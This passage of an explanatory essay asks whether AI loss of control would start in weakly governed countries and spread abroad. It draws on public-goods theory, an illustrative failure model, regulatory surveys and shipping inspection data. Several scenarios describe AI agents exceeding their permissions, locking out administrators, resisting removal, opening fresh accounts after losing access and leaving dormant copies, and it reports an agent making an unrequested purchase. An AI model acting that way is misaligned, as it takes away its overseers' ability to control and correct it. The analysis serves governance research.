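# Would loss of control over AI begin in the weakest jurisdictions and spread across borders?

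## What is a local loss of control, and what makes a jurisdiction weak?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. It can range from a lapse that someone soon corrects to a permanent loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, traces the idea to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Rising AI capabilities have revived the idea, especially the capabilities of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction.

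One version of the worry concerns geography. Governments differ a great deal in how well they can oversee AI, and AI systems cross borders easily. So control might fail first in a country with little capacity for oversight, and the failure might then reach everybody else. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, makes the claim in nearly those terms. Jurisdictions with weaker rules or limited technical capacity "may become inadvertent sources of harm", and the failures and misuse that start there travel abroad. (A jurisdiction is a territory with its own laws and authorities, usually a state, sometimes a bloc such as the European Union or a part of a federation.)

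Tran describes two ways problems can spread across borders. Companies in many countries build products on the same few foundation models (large general-purpose systems), so an error in one of these models turns up in every product built on it. Bad data or outputs from one country can also enter the training data of later models elsewhere, which leaves even a well-governed state exposed.

This is in tension with Tran's other claim that a failure at any point in the AI supply chain can cascade across borders, whatever regulations apply to the people who caused it. If that is right, weak regulation doesn't make failures more likely to spread, and could matter only for how often they start. Tran's paper is about legal liability, and its argument rests on how AI supply chains work rather than on a count of incidents.

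*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) offers a narrower version for countries at war. In a fragile state worn down by long conflict, short-staffed officials may hand intelligence work, coordination and decisions to AI. A failure there would be harder to observe, attribute and stop. The paper describes this as its most speculative part and does not quantify it. The scenario also depends on such states and armed groups obtaining highly capable AI, and the paper acknowledges that AI-enabled monitoring might make failures easier to see.

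### Degrees of lost control

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Oversight means the checks that a developer, user or state makes on a system, including testing, monitoring and the power to stop it. The study also found no shared criteria for detecting loss of control and no clear threshold at which it should trigger an emergency response.

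Other definitions are stricter than RAND's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that a system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", whether people ceded it passively or AI systems actively undermined it. These definitions leave little room for a *local* loss of control. If an agent escaped its owner's control in one country but a neighbouring country could easily switch it off, it would not be outside everyone's control. Yet the worry about loss of control spreading across borders starts with this kind of event, which RAND's definition can include.

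Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to organise the definitions of loss of control using scenarios. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to assess. They sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

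*Deviation* is a failure that does some harm and is easy to stop. In one example, a user asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking.

*Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, though doing so may require great sacrifices. In one scenario, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. Staff take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. A household might have an operation cancelled and find supermarket shelves partly empty for weeks.

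*Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The main case is human extinction. In a hypothetical everyday example, water, power and food deliveries everywhere depend on AI systems that nobody can switch off or replace. The supplies stop, and nobody is ever able to restart them.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is a sum of money, about $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 risk assessment in which US security agencies counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more; the Apollo team adjusted that for inflation. They then placed a loss of *D* dollars on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

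100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

where $550 trillion marks the top. The $1.4 billion line falls at about 62. Eight of the 12 priced scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none fell below the line.

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence because the scenarios gave them too little information to estimate persistence separately. The chart therefore has no place for an agent that does little damage but that nobody can get rid of, which is a problem if the concern is failures that cross borders. They also based the dollar threshold on the United States because most of the literature sets its scenarios there, even though people often worry about weak jurisdictions. A loss of $1 billion would fall below that threshold, yet it is more than some small island states produce in a year. The three degrees are still useful, but the boundary between them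 should depend on the size of the country.

The Apollo team reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees, but they concede that some deviations may be early warnings of worse and that it can be hard to say when control was lost. For a question about where failures begin, it makes more sense to count deviation as the lowest degree of loss of control. Strict loss of control reaches every nation by definition, even if events in a single country set it off, so whether failures spread is an open question only for deviation and bounded loss.

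### Whose control?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that few writers in this literature, even those who discuss loss of control at length, say what control is, who had it, or what exactly they have lost. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is always relative to a holder and a level, so the same event may leave one group without control while another still has it.

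The Operator purchase shows why it matters whose control is lost. The shopper briefly lost control of the agent, but OpenAI could presumably still have shut it down, and no government was involved. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in specifying this. It says control is lost when *developers* can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This definition is clear, but it complicates the geographical claim, since the developer of a model that fails in Nairobi or Lima is probably in another country.

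Chin and colleagues also mention a sceptical reply, that people never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. This somewhat weakens the idea of weak jurisdictions, because a government that never had anyone able to inspect a foreign model had no control over that model to lose. But it can still lose the ability to keep its hospitals open or its payments running, and under the definition by goals that is a loss of control even if the AI gains no control over anything.

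This definition is broad. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time, and many ordinary mishaps would qualify. RAND's wording is better for identifying an event, after which we can ask the question that Chin and colleagues add: who could constrain the system before, and who can now? That question also makes the word "local" usable. A local failure is a loss of control whose direct effects at first stay within one organisation or one country, even if people elsewhere could still stop the system.

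### Three ways to be weak

Chin and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to stay in control needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. A state needs the same loop, and it can break at each point. Officials may lack the technical ability to notice that an AI system has failed. They may notice but have no law that lets them order anyone to act. Or they may have the law but be unable or unwilling to enforce it. State capacity, meaning a government's practical ability to find out what is happening on its territory and to enforce its decisions, covers noticing and enforcing. It doesn't cover having a law, which even a rich, well-run state can choose not to pass.

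Britain comes close to that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in which agents under test took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Few governments could have detected as much. Yet according to Chatham House, a London policy institute, the British government pledged to regulate AI and then turned to securing American investment instead. The pattern seems common. Across the twenty jurisdictions studied, governments gave almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings.

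Unenforced law is easiest to find in poorer countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covered 135 countries. Where governments had active AI frameworks, it found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South. Many of those frameworks are not binding, so the figures measure follow-through in general rather than the enforcement of statutes. Rich countries also fail to enforce their laws. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images of children, there was no gap in the law, because such material is not protected expression anywhere. California's attorney general invoked state law, but the global response still failed, according to a commentary in Just Security, an American forum on law and policy. This was misuse more than lost control, but a government would need much the same powers against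 a runaway agent.

Few governments, rich or poor, are equipped to notice a loss of control. Developers know what data they used and what went wrong in their own tests, but they keep much of this information private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A wealthy government without its own testing institute may know little more about a new model than a poor one does.

There is no single ranking of jurisdictions from strong to weak. Peru has one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South, according to a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, and on paper that puts it ahead of Britain. The kind of weakness also affects how a failure would unfold. A failure may run for months if nobody is able to detect it, and if officials do see it but have no law to enforce, they may have to ask the company to stop.

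### Four places

It is often unclear which country an AI failure happened in. An Australian mayor once considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The developer was American, but the harm was to his reputation in Australia, and Tran uses the case to show how quickly questions of jurisdiction multiply. For an AI agent, we need to distinguish where developers built the model, where it runs, where people use it, and where the harm occurs.

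An AI system can be trained, deployed and hosted in three different countries and cause harm in a fourth. Suppose a company in the United States trains a model and publishes its weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. A freight firm in Kenya sets it up as a booking agent on servers it rents in Finland. Told to clear a backlog, the agent uses stored passwords to rewrite delivery slots at a port in Brazil. Lorries queue for miles, and a shipment of insulin spoils. The Kenyan staff withdraw the agent's access, but it has already opened a second account and carries on.

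The American developer can no longer constrain the system, having given up that power by publishing the weights. The Kenyan firm could constrain it until that morning. The Finnish hosting company can still cut the power, but it sees only a customer who pays on time. The Brazilian port can see the damage but has no authority over the others. The control loop now runs through several countries, with the sensing in Brazil and the means of intervention in Finland. If a Brazilian official reaches the right person at the hosting company within the hour, this is a deviation. But if Finnish law gives nobody grounds to disconnect a paying customer, it could last for weeks, and Finland would be the relevant weak jurisdiction despite being rich and well governed.

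Control failed first in Kenya, in the sense that people there were the first to lose a power they had held over the agent. That seems the most natural meaning of "first", and it narrows the claim about weak jurisdictions. Schwab and colleagues point out that developers build most of the leading models in the United States and China. A failure during training or testing will therefore usually begin in one of those two countries, both of which have ample technical capacity. Countries with little capacity are involved mainly as places where models run, where people use them, or where the harm occurs.

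### Two claims

The worry combines two claims. The *origin claim* is that control fails first in weak jurisdictions. The *spread claim* is that a local failure, wherever it begins, then reaches other countries.

The claim that loss of control would spread across borders concerns only contagion, in which a failure moves from one place to others because of the links between them. A flaw in a base model that appears in forty countries at once has a shared cause, and would have appeared even if those countries had no dealings with each other. Tran's base-model route is mostly of this sort, while the route through contaminated training data is contagion.

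Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes close to assuming that loss of control would spread across borders, writing that an incident may occur in a single state but the system's entrenchment is a global matter. He also gives a reason to expect the answer to depend on the type of failure. An accidental failure, such as one caused by many agents interacting faster than people can follow, tends to end once someone breaks the connections. But a system that works against its overseers may adapt, and may leave dormant copies of itself on other machines.

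The origin claim and the spread claim can each be true without the other. An agent might wreck the land registry of a country where no one could detect the damage for a year, and the damage might stop at the border because nothing abroad depended on those records. That would fit the origin claim but count against the spread claim. Or an agent might escape from a well-funded laboratory in a rich country and spread through a service that half the world uses, so that the harm reached weak countries without starting there.

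Even if both are true, the worry does not quite follow. Failures might start most often in weak jurisdictions, and local failures might often spread, but only from places with many outside connections. If weak jurisdictions had few such connections, their many failures would stay within their borders, and the failures that spread abroad would start elsewhere.

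## When does everyone's safety depend on the weakest member?

The worry about weak jurisdictions reflects the proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Economists make this idea precise in the theory of public goods. A public good, such as a clear night sky, is something one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and nobody can shut others out of it. Because people benefit whether or not they pay, they are tempted to let others pay, which economists call free riding. Free riding is harder to prevent between countries because no world government can tax them.

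In 1983 the UCLA economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that people's contributions to a public good can combine in more than one way. Economists had previously assumed that the amount of the good was the sum of the contributions. If *n* members contribute x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, they all enjoy an amount X of the good.

The supply of some goods is the sum of everyone's contributions, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are an example. As the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), it doesn't matter where the cuts take place.

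For others, only the best single effort counts, so X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Barrett's example is the knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine. American researchers worked it out with American money, and the whole world could then use it.

The smallest contribution sets the level of a *weakest-link good* for everyone. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), Hirshleifer's correction to the original paper, gives the formula as X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody, so any height the neighbours add above that level is wasted.

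People behave differently under the three rules. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to the chance that a computer system keeps working when two people look after it. If the sum of their efforts counts, the person who gains more per unit of cost normally does all the work. If the smaller effort counts, anyone who does less also gets less, so each person matches the other up to the level they would have wanted anyway, and whoever gains least per unit of cost sets the level for both. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on volunteers and found, as it predicts, that free riding is rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

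If AI safety is a weakest-link good, members may match each other's low effort as well as high effort. Suppose two players can each pay 1, and each receives 2 only if both pay. If both pay, each gains 1. But a player who expects the other not to pay won't pay either, since paying alone means losing 1, and if neither pays, neither has a reason to change. Cornes and Hartley (2007) note in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that experiments have not supported the assumption that players settle on the best of the possible outcomes. Varian found that when the cost of effort differs between members, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more members join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost is very high.

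### The case of smallpox

Disease eradication is an almost perfect example of an effort that depends on its weakest member. A disease is not eradicated while it survives anywhere in nature, so a single country can foil the entire effort.

Countries had exceptionally strong incentives to eradicate smallpox. By Barrett's figures, about $100 million in international assistance over ten years saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1. Eradication allowed rich countries that had long been free of the disease to stop vaccinating. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one would have had a strong reason to do the same, since it too could then stop vaccinating for good.

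Even so, the campaign nearly failed. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, found that money for that help was hard to raise, which the theory had not predicted. Other countries declined to begin. In 1960 a World Health Organization conference urged governments to synchronise their campaigns so that infections would not spread back and forth between countries. Brazil, which had more smallpox than any other country in the Americas, and many African states did not start vaccination programmes, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of the campaign's lessons for fighting malaria.

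So a weakest link may be unwilling or unable, and each problem needs a different remedy. The two-player game covers only unwillingness. Most of the states that people have in mind when they worry about AI are closer to being unable, because they can't inspect a model even if they want to.

Barrett also lists defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, and expects governments to handle it badly. A country gets only a fraction of the global benefit of its own prevention, and it can't count on every other country to stop an attack. It will therefore tend to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. A government that doubts its neighbours' oversight of AI would have similar reasons to prepare to limit the damage at home.

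### Which kind of good is AI safety?

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, made an early attempt to answer this. It used a later version of Barrett's scheme, which also includes mutual restraint (countries refrain from an action, such as using nuclear weapons) and coordination on a common standard. The group classed the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system under best single effort, along with defending the Earth against asteroids. One country's solution would serve everybody, so some country would probably make a serious attempt. The group put the problem of stopping governments from seizing the benefits of such a system for themselves under mutual restraint.

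AI Impacts did not class any part of AI safety as a weakest-link good. It was considering a future in which governments lead AI development, and noted that industry led it at the time. It also expected a serious attempt at a technical solution only if countries were not racing each other. Neither condition holds today, with a handful of rival companies at the frontier.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), by a group convened around Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, sorts parts of AI safety into three kinds of public good. It classes shared standards for assessing AI systems as a total-effort good, and breakthroughs such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified, as a best-shot good. It classes basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods and recommends them for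 every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, just as a disease outbreak can.

They are tentative about all this and decline to say which framing is best. They worry that if safety becomes everybody's responsibility, the leading developers and their governments will feel less responsible. A best-shot breakthrough may be awkward to share, because research that makes models safer often makes them more capable too. They also grant that most of the risk may come from a few countries.

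That last concession weakens the analogy with disease. A virus can circulate in any populated country, but a country where hardly anyone runs a capable AI system has little that could get out of control, however poor its oversight. The minimum treats every member's effort as equally important, regardless of how much AI that member has to oversee.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* contains a better argument for the weakest-link view. It points out that a few notorious incidents anywhere in the world can create enough unease to keep everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits. On this argument, a failure in one country can harm the others even if only the news of it crosses borders. Each country therefore depends on every other to avoid such incidents, but they can happen in strong countries as well as weak ones.

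### From a minimum to a product

A dyke has a height, and the sea either clears it or doesn't. Oversight of AI is more a matter of chance. Good oversight makes a serious failure unlikely in a given year without ruling it out, so each country contributes a probability of getting through the year safely. If failures in different countries are independent of each other, the chance that all of them get through is the product of those probabilities:

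P(no failure anywhere) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Engineers call this Lusser's law, and NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, traces it to the team that built the V-1 missile in the Second World War. A missile with a hundred essential parts, each 99% reliable, works only 37% of the time, even though no part is weak.

If each of 190 countries has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance that none of them has one is 0.999¹⁹⁰, or about 83%. The minimum would be 99.9%, which is far too high because it ignores how small risks accumulate. If one country has a 20% chance instead, the product falls to about 66%.

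One bad country therefore matters a great deal, but the others matter too. If an aid programme halves the risk in the weak country, from 20% to 10%, the chance of a safe year rises from 66% to 74%. If the other 189 countries halve their own tiny risks instead, the chance rises to 73%. Under the minimum, their work would have achieved nothing.

The product lies between the sum and the minimum. Hirshleifer had already allowed for goods of this intermediate sort, by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smallest ones the most weight. Cornes and Hartley use a formula with a dial on it:

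X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are weights. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls towards zero, it approaches a product of the contributions, each raised to a power, and as ρ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Cornes and Hartley call goods between the sum and the minimum "weaker-link". For these goods, a little extra effort helps most where effort is lowest, but it still helps elsewhere. In the example with 190 countries, cutting the weak country's risk by a tenth of a percentage point helps about a quarter more than cutting a strong country's risk by the same amount.

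The minimum is exactly right for probabilities when a single threat tests every country at once and anything bad enough to defeat a strong country also defeats all the weaker ones. A strong country then never fails unless the weakest does too, so the chance that nobody fails is the weakest country's chance of avoiding failure, 80% in the example. Anarchia fits this case because the same sea presses on every dyke. A dangerous new version of a model that the whole world uses might fit it too. If failures tend to happen together but a strong country sometimes fails when a weaker one doesn't, the figure will lie between 66% and 80%.

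Even on Anarchia, though, the islanders' safety depends less on the weakest member than it seems to. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander can build a dyke around the whole of their own land. If two people share a square island equally, each has a coast two sides long, and a wall across the middle adds a third. By building half as much dyke again, either of them can stay dry whatever the neighbour does. Cooperation still saves money, because together they need only four lengths of dyke instead of the five they would need if they built separately.

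Everyone's safety depends on the weakest member when a breach anywhere reaches everyone and no member can feasibly protect itself separately. Smallpox came close to meeting both conditions. Whether AI failures meet them depends on how those failures cross borders. Multiplying the countries' chances of avoiding a failure gives the chance that no country has one, but this measures everyone's safety only if every failure spreads.

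### Who fails first?

None of these formulas includes how much AI each country has, which matters a good deal for where failure is likely to come first. The model below illustrates what that likelihood depends on. Its figures are invented, so it can't predict which real country will fail first.

A country's expected failures per year equal the amount of capable AI in use there multiplied by the failure rate per unit. A unit might be one agent working for a year. Suppose country A is rich and uses 900,000 units a year, with 1 failure per million units. Country B uses 20,000 units and has 10 failures per million, so its oversight is ten times worse. A can then expect 0.9 failures a year and B 0.2.

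In any short stretch of time, the chance of a failure in each country is proportional to its rate. If a failure does happen somewhere, the chance that it is in A is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

Because the rates are constant, this holds at every moment, and the probability that A fails first is also 82%. B's oversight is much worse, but A has 45 times as much AI, so B would be more likely to fail first only if its failure rate per unit were more than 45 times A's.

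Other countries care about failures that spread, so the model also needs *containment*, which means stopping a failure before it reaches other organisations or countries. Suppose A contains 95% of its failures, because it has engineers on call and officials with the power to disconnect systems, and B contains 50%.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Units of capable AI in use | 900,000 | 20,000 |
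| Failures per million units a year | 1 | 10 |
| Expected failures a year | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Share of failures contained | 95% | 50% |
| Expected uncontained failures a year | 0.045 | 0.1 |

The probability that the first uncontained failure is in B is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 69%. B fails ten times as often per unit of AI and lets ten times as large a share of its failures escape, so its rate of uncontained failures per unit is a hundred times A's. This more than offsets A having 45 times as much AI. The country most likely to have the first failure can therefore differ from the country most likely to have the first uncontained failure, even with the same two countries and the same failure rates.

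The first failure of any kind would also come much earlier than the first uncontained one, after about eleven months on average compared with nearly seven years. By the time of the first uncontained failure, six or seven contained ones will typically have happened, about nine in ten of them in A. Anyone who read the record at that point would see several accidents in the rich country, A, and few or none in the poor one, B, and might well conclude that B was nothing to worry about.

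The result is sensitive to the containment figures. If A contained 85% of its failures instead of 95%, it would also be the more likely source of the first uncontained failure. Nobody has good estimates of these figures for real countries.

The odds also depend on whether we mean one weak country or weak countries in general. If there are ten countries like B alongside A, the chance that the first failure happens in one of the ten rises to 69%, but the chance for each is only 7%. The claim that control will fail first "in a weak jurisdiction" may therefore be right even if no particular weak jurisdiction is likely to go first.

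### What the model assumes

The arithmetic rests on three assumptions, and all of them are doubtful.

The model assumes that failures are independent, so a failure in A makes one in B neither more nor less likely. If both countries run the same AI model and it has a flaw, they may fail at almost the same time, and the order would mean little. Independence also rules out a failure in one country causing another abroad, which is what the spread claim is about, so the model covers only failures that start domestically.

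The calculation assumes that failure rates stay constant. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, calculates a system's failure rate from those of its parts in much the same way, but only for parts that nobody repairs. Governments and companies do make repairs. For example, A might tighten its oversight after a frightening failure, which would lower its rate. Rates could also rise as agents become more capable and people give them more important work. If B's use of AI grew fivefold and everything else stayed the same, B would become slightly more likely than A to fail first.

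The model gives each country a fixed stock of AI, but companies can choose where to run theirs. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with less burdensome rules. Shipping has long had this problem, and the version of Barrett's scheme that AI Impacts used lists the reflagging of vessels among its weakest-link examples. Suppose 100,000 units move from A to B and take on B's failure rate. A's expected failures drop to 0.8 a year and B's rise to 1.2, so B now has a 60% chance of failing first. The combined total rises from 1.1 a year to 2. The size of this effect depends on whether the failure rate is set by the country or the company. A company that brought its own careful staff and procedures might keep its old rate, and then the move would change very little.

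## Why might control fail first where oversight is weak?

The first-failure model includes the assumption that a country with poor oversight has more failures per unit of AI. People who expect control to fail there first give several reasons. Governments may lack the rules and staff to catch a problem early. Companies that dislike rules may move there. And anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, including people no developer or official is watching.

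### Missing rules and staff

A government that requires developers to test their models and companies to report accidents has some chance of stopping a small failure before it grows. Schwab and colleagues examined which of twenty "AI middle powers" do this. These are jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. In June and July 2026, they searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms everywhere, and read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills themselves instead of summaries.

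They kept 101 documents and coded 382 provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks; testing models and checking claims about them; banning certain uses or capabilities and watching for breaches; and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search turned up nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

Only the European Union has binding, cross-sector AI law in all four areas. Japan and Kenya cover all four areas without any binding law. Chile and Nigeria have only unpassed bills. South Africa has nothing, because its one candidate, a draft national AI policy, was gone by April 2026 without having been adopted. Across the sample, 22% of provisions are in binding law.

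The gaps are wide on the points that matter most for loss of control. Only four provisions, three in New South Wales and one in India, call for testing whether people can stop or override a system. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample currently has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

These gaps don't follow wealth very closely. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions impose no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI, including Canada, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Switzerland has only one relevant document, so if missing law determined where control failed first, it would be more likely to fail there than in Kenya.

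The shortage of government staff who can examine AI models is a better argument that loss of control would begin where oversight is weak. The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). Kenya is the only African member, and none are from Latin America or South Asia. Membership is an imperfect guide, since India has an institute but does not belong to the network, but most of the world's governments have no team that could examine a frontier model.

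Teams that respond to cyberattacks are much more common. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, counts 143 national computer incident response teams on an undated page, which leaves roughly fifty countries without one by its count. Such a team knows how to isolate a compromised server, which would help against a runaway agent even if nobody on the team understood the model. An ITU (2024) resolution supports these teams on the grounds that attackers could use the networks of less-prepared countries to attack networks elsewhere, a concern similar to the one about AI in weak jurisdictions.

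The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from a China-based international body, compares the preparedness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. High-income countries score much higher than the rest. Upper-middle-income countries score about the same overall as the poorer ones, but the poorer group contains only three countries, so the comparison provides little evidence about the states that people worry about most.

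Even in this fairly rich sample, only about a fifth of countries have stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do once deployed. About a quarter have them for reporting incidents and near misses, and around 40% for emergency response and recovery.

Countries can also lack capacity in several ways. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity governance in the Global South, reports that scholars now distinguish shortages of infrastructure, technical talent, influence in international negotiations, and institutions that can enforce international norms at home. Passing an AI law does not by itself give a country the servers or engineers it lacks.

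### Does the written law matter?

A count of laws is a poor measure of what companies and officials do. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge this, since they recorded what documents require and did not check whether anyone complies. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding law in any of the four areas. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models without a statutory mandate because developers agree to submit them. Binding laws may also be weakly enforced. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement of the EU's AI Act against frontier developers politically fragile.

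Another reason the EU got full marks is that the team built the marking scheme partly from EU law. They left out defence and the two main centres of frontier development, the United States and China.

That last omission matters a great deal to the claim that loss of control would begin in the weakest jurisdictions, because a country that imports its AI relies mostly on the foreign developer's testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are still voluntary, so the developer decides how carefully to test, and the same model is then used in Berlin and Johannesburg.

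South Africa lacks supervision of the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI models. The argument that control may fail first where rules are missing therefore applies to failures that begin in use, such as when someone gives an agent too many permissions and nobody checks its work.

Older institutions can fill part of the gap in overseeing how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance from financial regulators often has real force because the regulators already supervise the firms that receive it. A bank supervisor can ask about AI agents at the next inspection even if parliament has not passed an AI law. This helps most in countries with good bank supervisors, which may be the ones with good institutions generally.

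### Offshore AI

Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", also known as regulatory arbitrage. If AI companies did this on a large scale, AI would concentrate in the places least able or willing to supervise it.

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), a commentary by a security scholar at the University at Albany, compares the prospect to offshore finance. Shell companies hold assets but have no real business of their own. A trust in Liechtenstein can own one in Jersey, which controls others in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht in Sardinia and a flat in Miami. Tax authorities in each place then struggle to reach the oligarch who uses the yacht.

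Nussbaum imagines a similar arrangement for a firm that wants to sway a neighbouring country's election with an AI text generator that has no safeguards. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm that it licenses from an Irish firm. The training data come from a country with few privacy rules, the data centre is in Brazil, and the profits go to Guernsey. This is deliberate misuse, but a careless operator could end up with the same structure. If its agents got out of control, no single government would see the whole operation.

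Nussbaum draws a second comparison with ships. Many owners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia, under what sailors call flags of convenience, to avoid costly safety requirements, taxes and labour rules. If owners can avoid rules this way with huge ships that anyone can track, he argues, it should be even easier with software.

Shipping does show that owners will move their registrations, but it is less obvious that ships under these flags are less safe. Under an agreement called the Paris MoU, maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those that are unfit to sail. The Paris MoU (2026) reports an overall detention rate of 4.18% for 2025. The table below uses figures from the Paris MoU's *White List* (2026), its *Black List* (2026) and, for South Korea, the grey list in between. The last column divides detentions by inspections.

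| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 139 | 1 | 0.7% |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The big flags of convenience are close to average. Panama is somewhat worse and returned to the white list only in July 2026. According to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*, critics had attacked its registry over substandard ships and "shadow fleet" tankers, and its administration responded with a purge. In the Asia-Pacific region, figures in the Tokyo MoU's *Flag performance list 2025* give Liberia a detention rate of 3.5% over the same three years, slightly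 lower than Britain's 3.7%.

The shipowners' own trade body takes a similar view. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that it gives the five largest open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships, at most one bad mark each on 19 criteria.

The lowest-ranked flags fit the stereotype. Inspectors detained almost a third of the ships they checked under Cameroon's flag, for example. But few ships fly such flags in these waters. The ten flags on the Paris black list had 397 detentions in the three years, while Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had 781. A detained ship was about twice as likely to come from the three big registers as from the ten worst flags, even though the worst flags' detention rate was more than three times as high. In the first-failure model, too, a large amount of activity can outweigh a low rate.

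Detentions are only a rough stand-in for accidents, because inspectors concentrate on ships that look risky and rates from small samples vary widely. Viet Nam is on the Paris MoU's black list after 9 detentions in 44 inspections, but it is on the Tokyo MoU's list of high performers in the Asia-Pacific, where its ships had 2,470 inspections. South Korea misses the Paris MoU's white list with a lower detention rate than Panama's, because a flag with few inspections needs a lower rate to qualify. A ship's flag may not even show who is responsible for the ship. The Tokyo authorities disregard the record of Sint Maarten, a Caribbean territory, because the ships flying its flag had registered fraudulently.

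The shipping record supports a weaker version of Nussbaum's argument. Loose registration rules did attract owners, and a few registries have terrible ships. But the registries that attracted most of the business are not much worse than average, probably in part because their ships need to enter ports where other governments inspect them.

### The shell-company experiment

Inspection records cover firms that know they may be checked. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman found a way to observe firms in offshore finance when those firms think nobody is looking.

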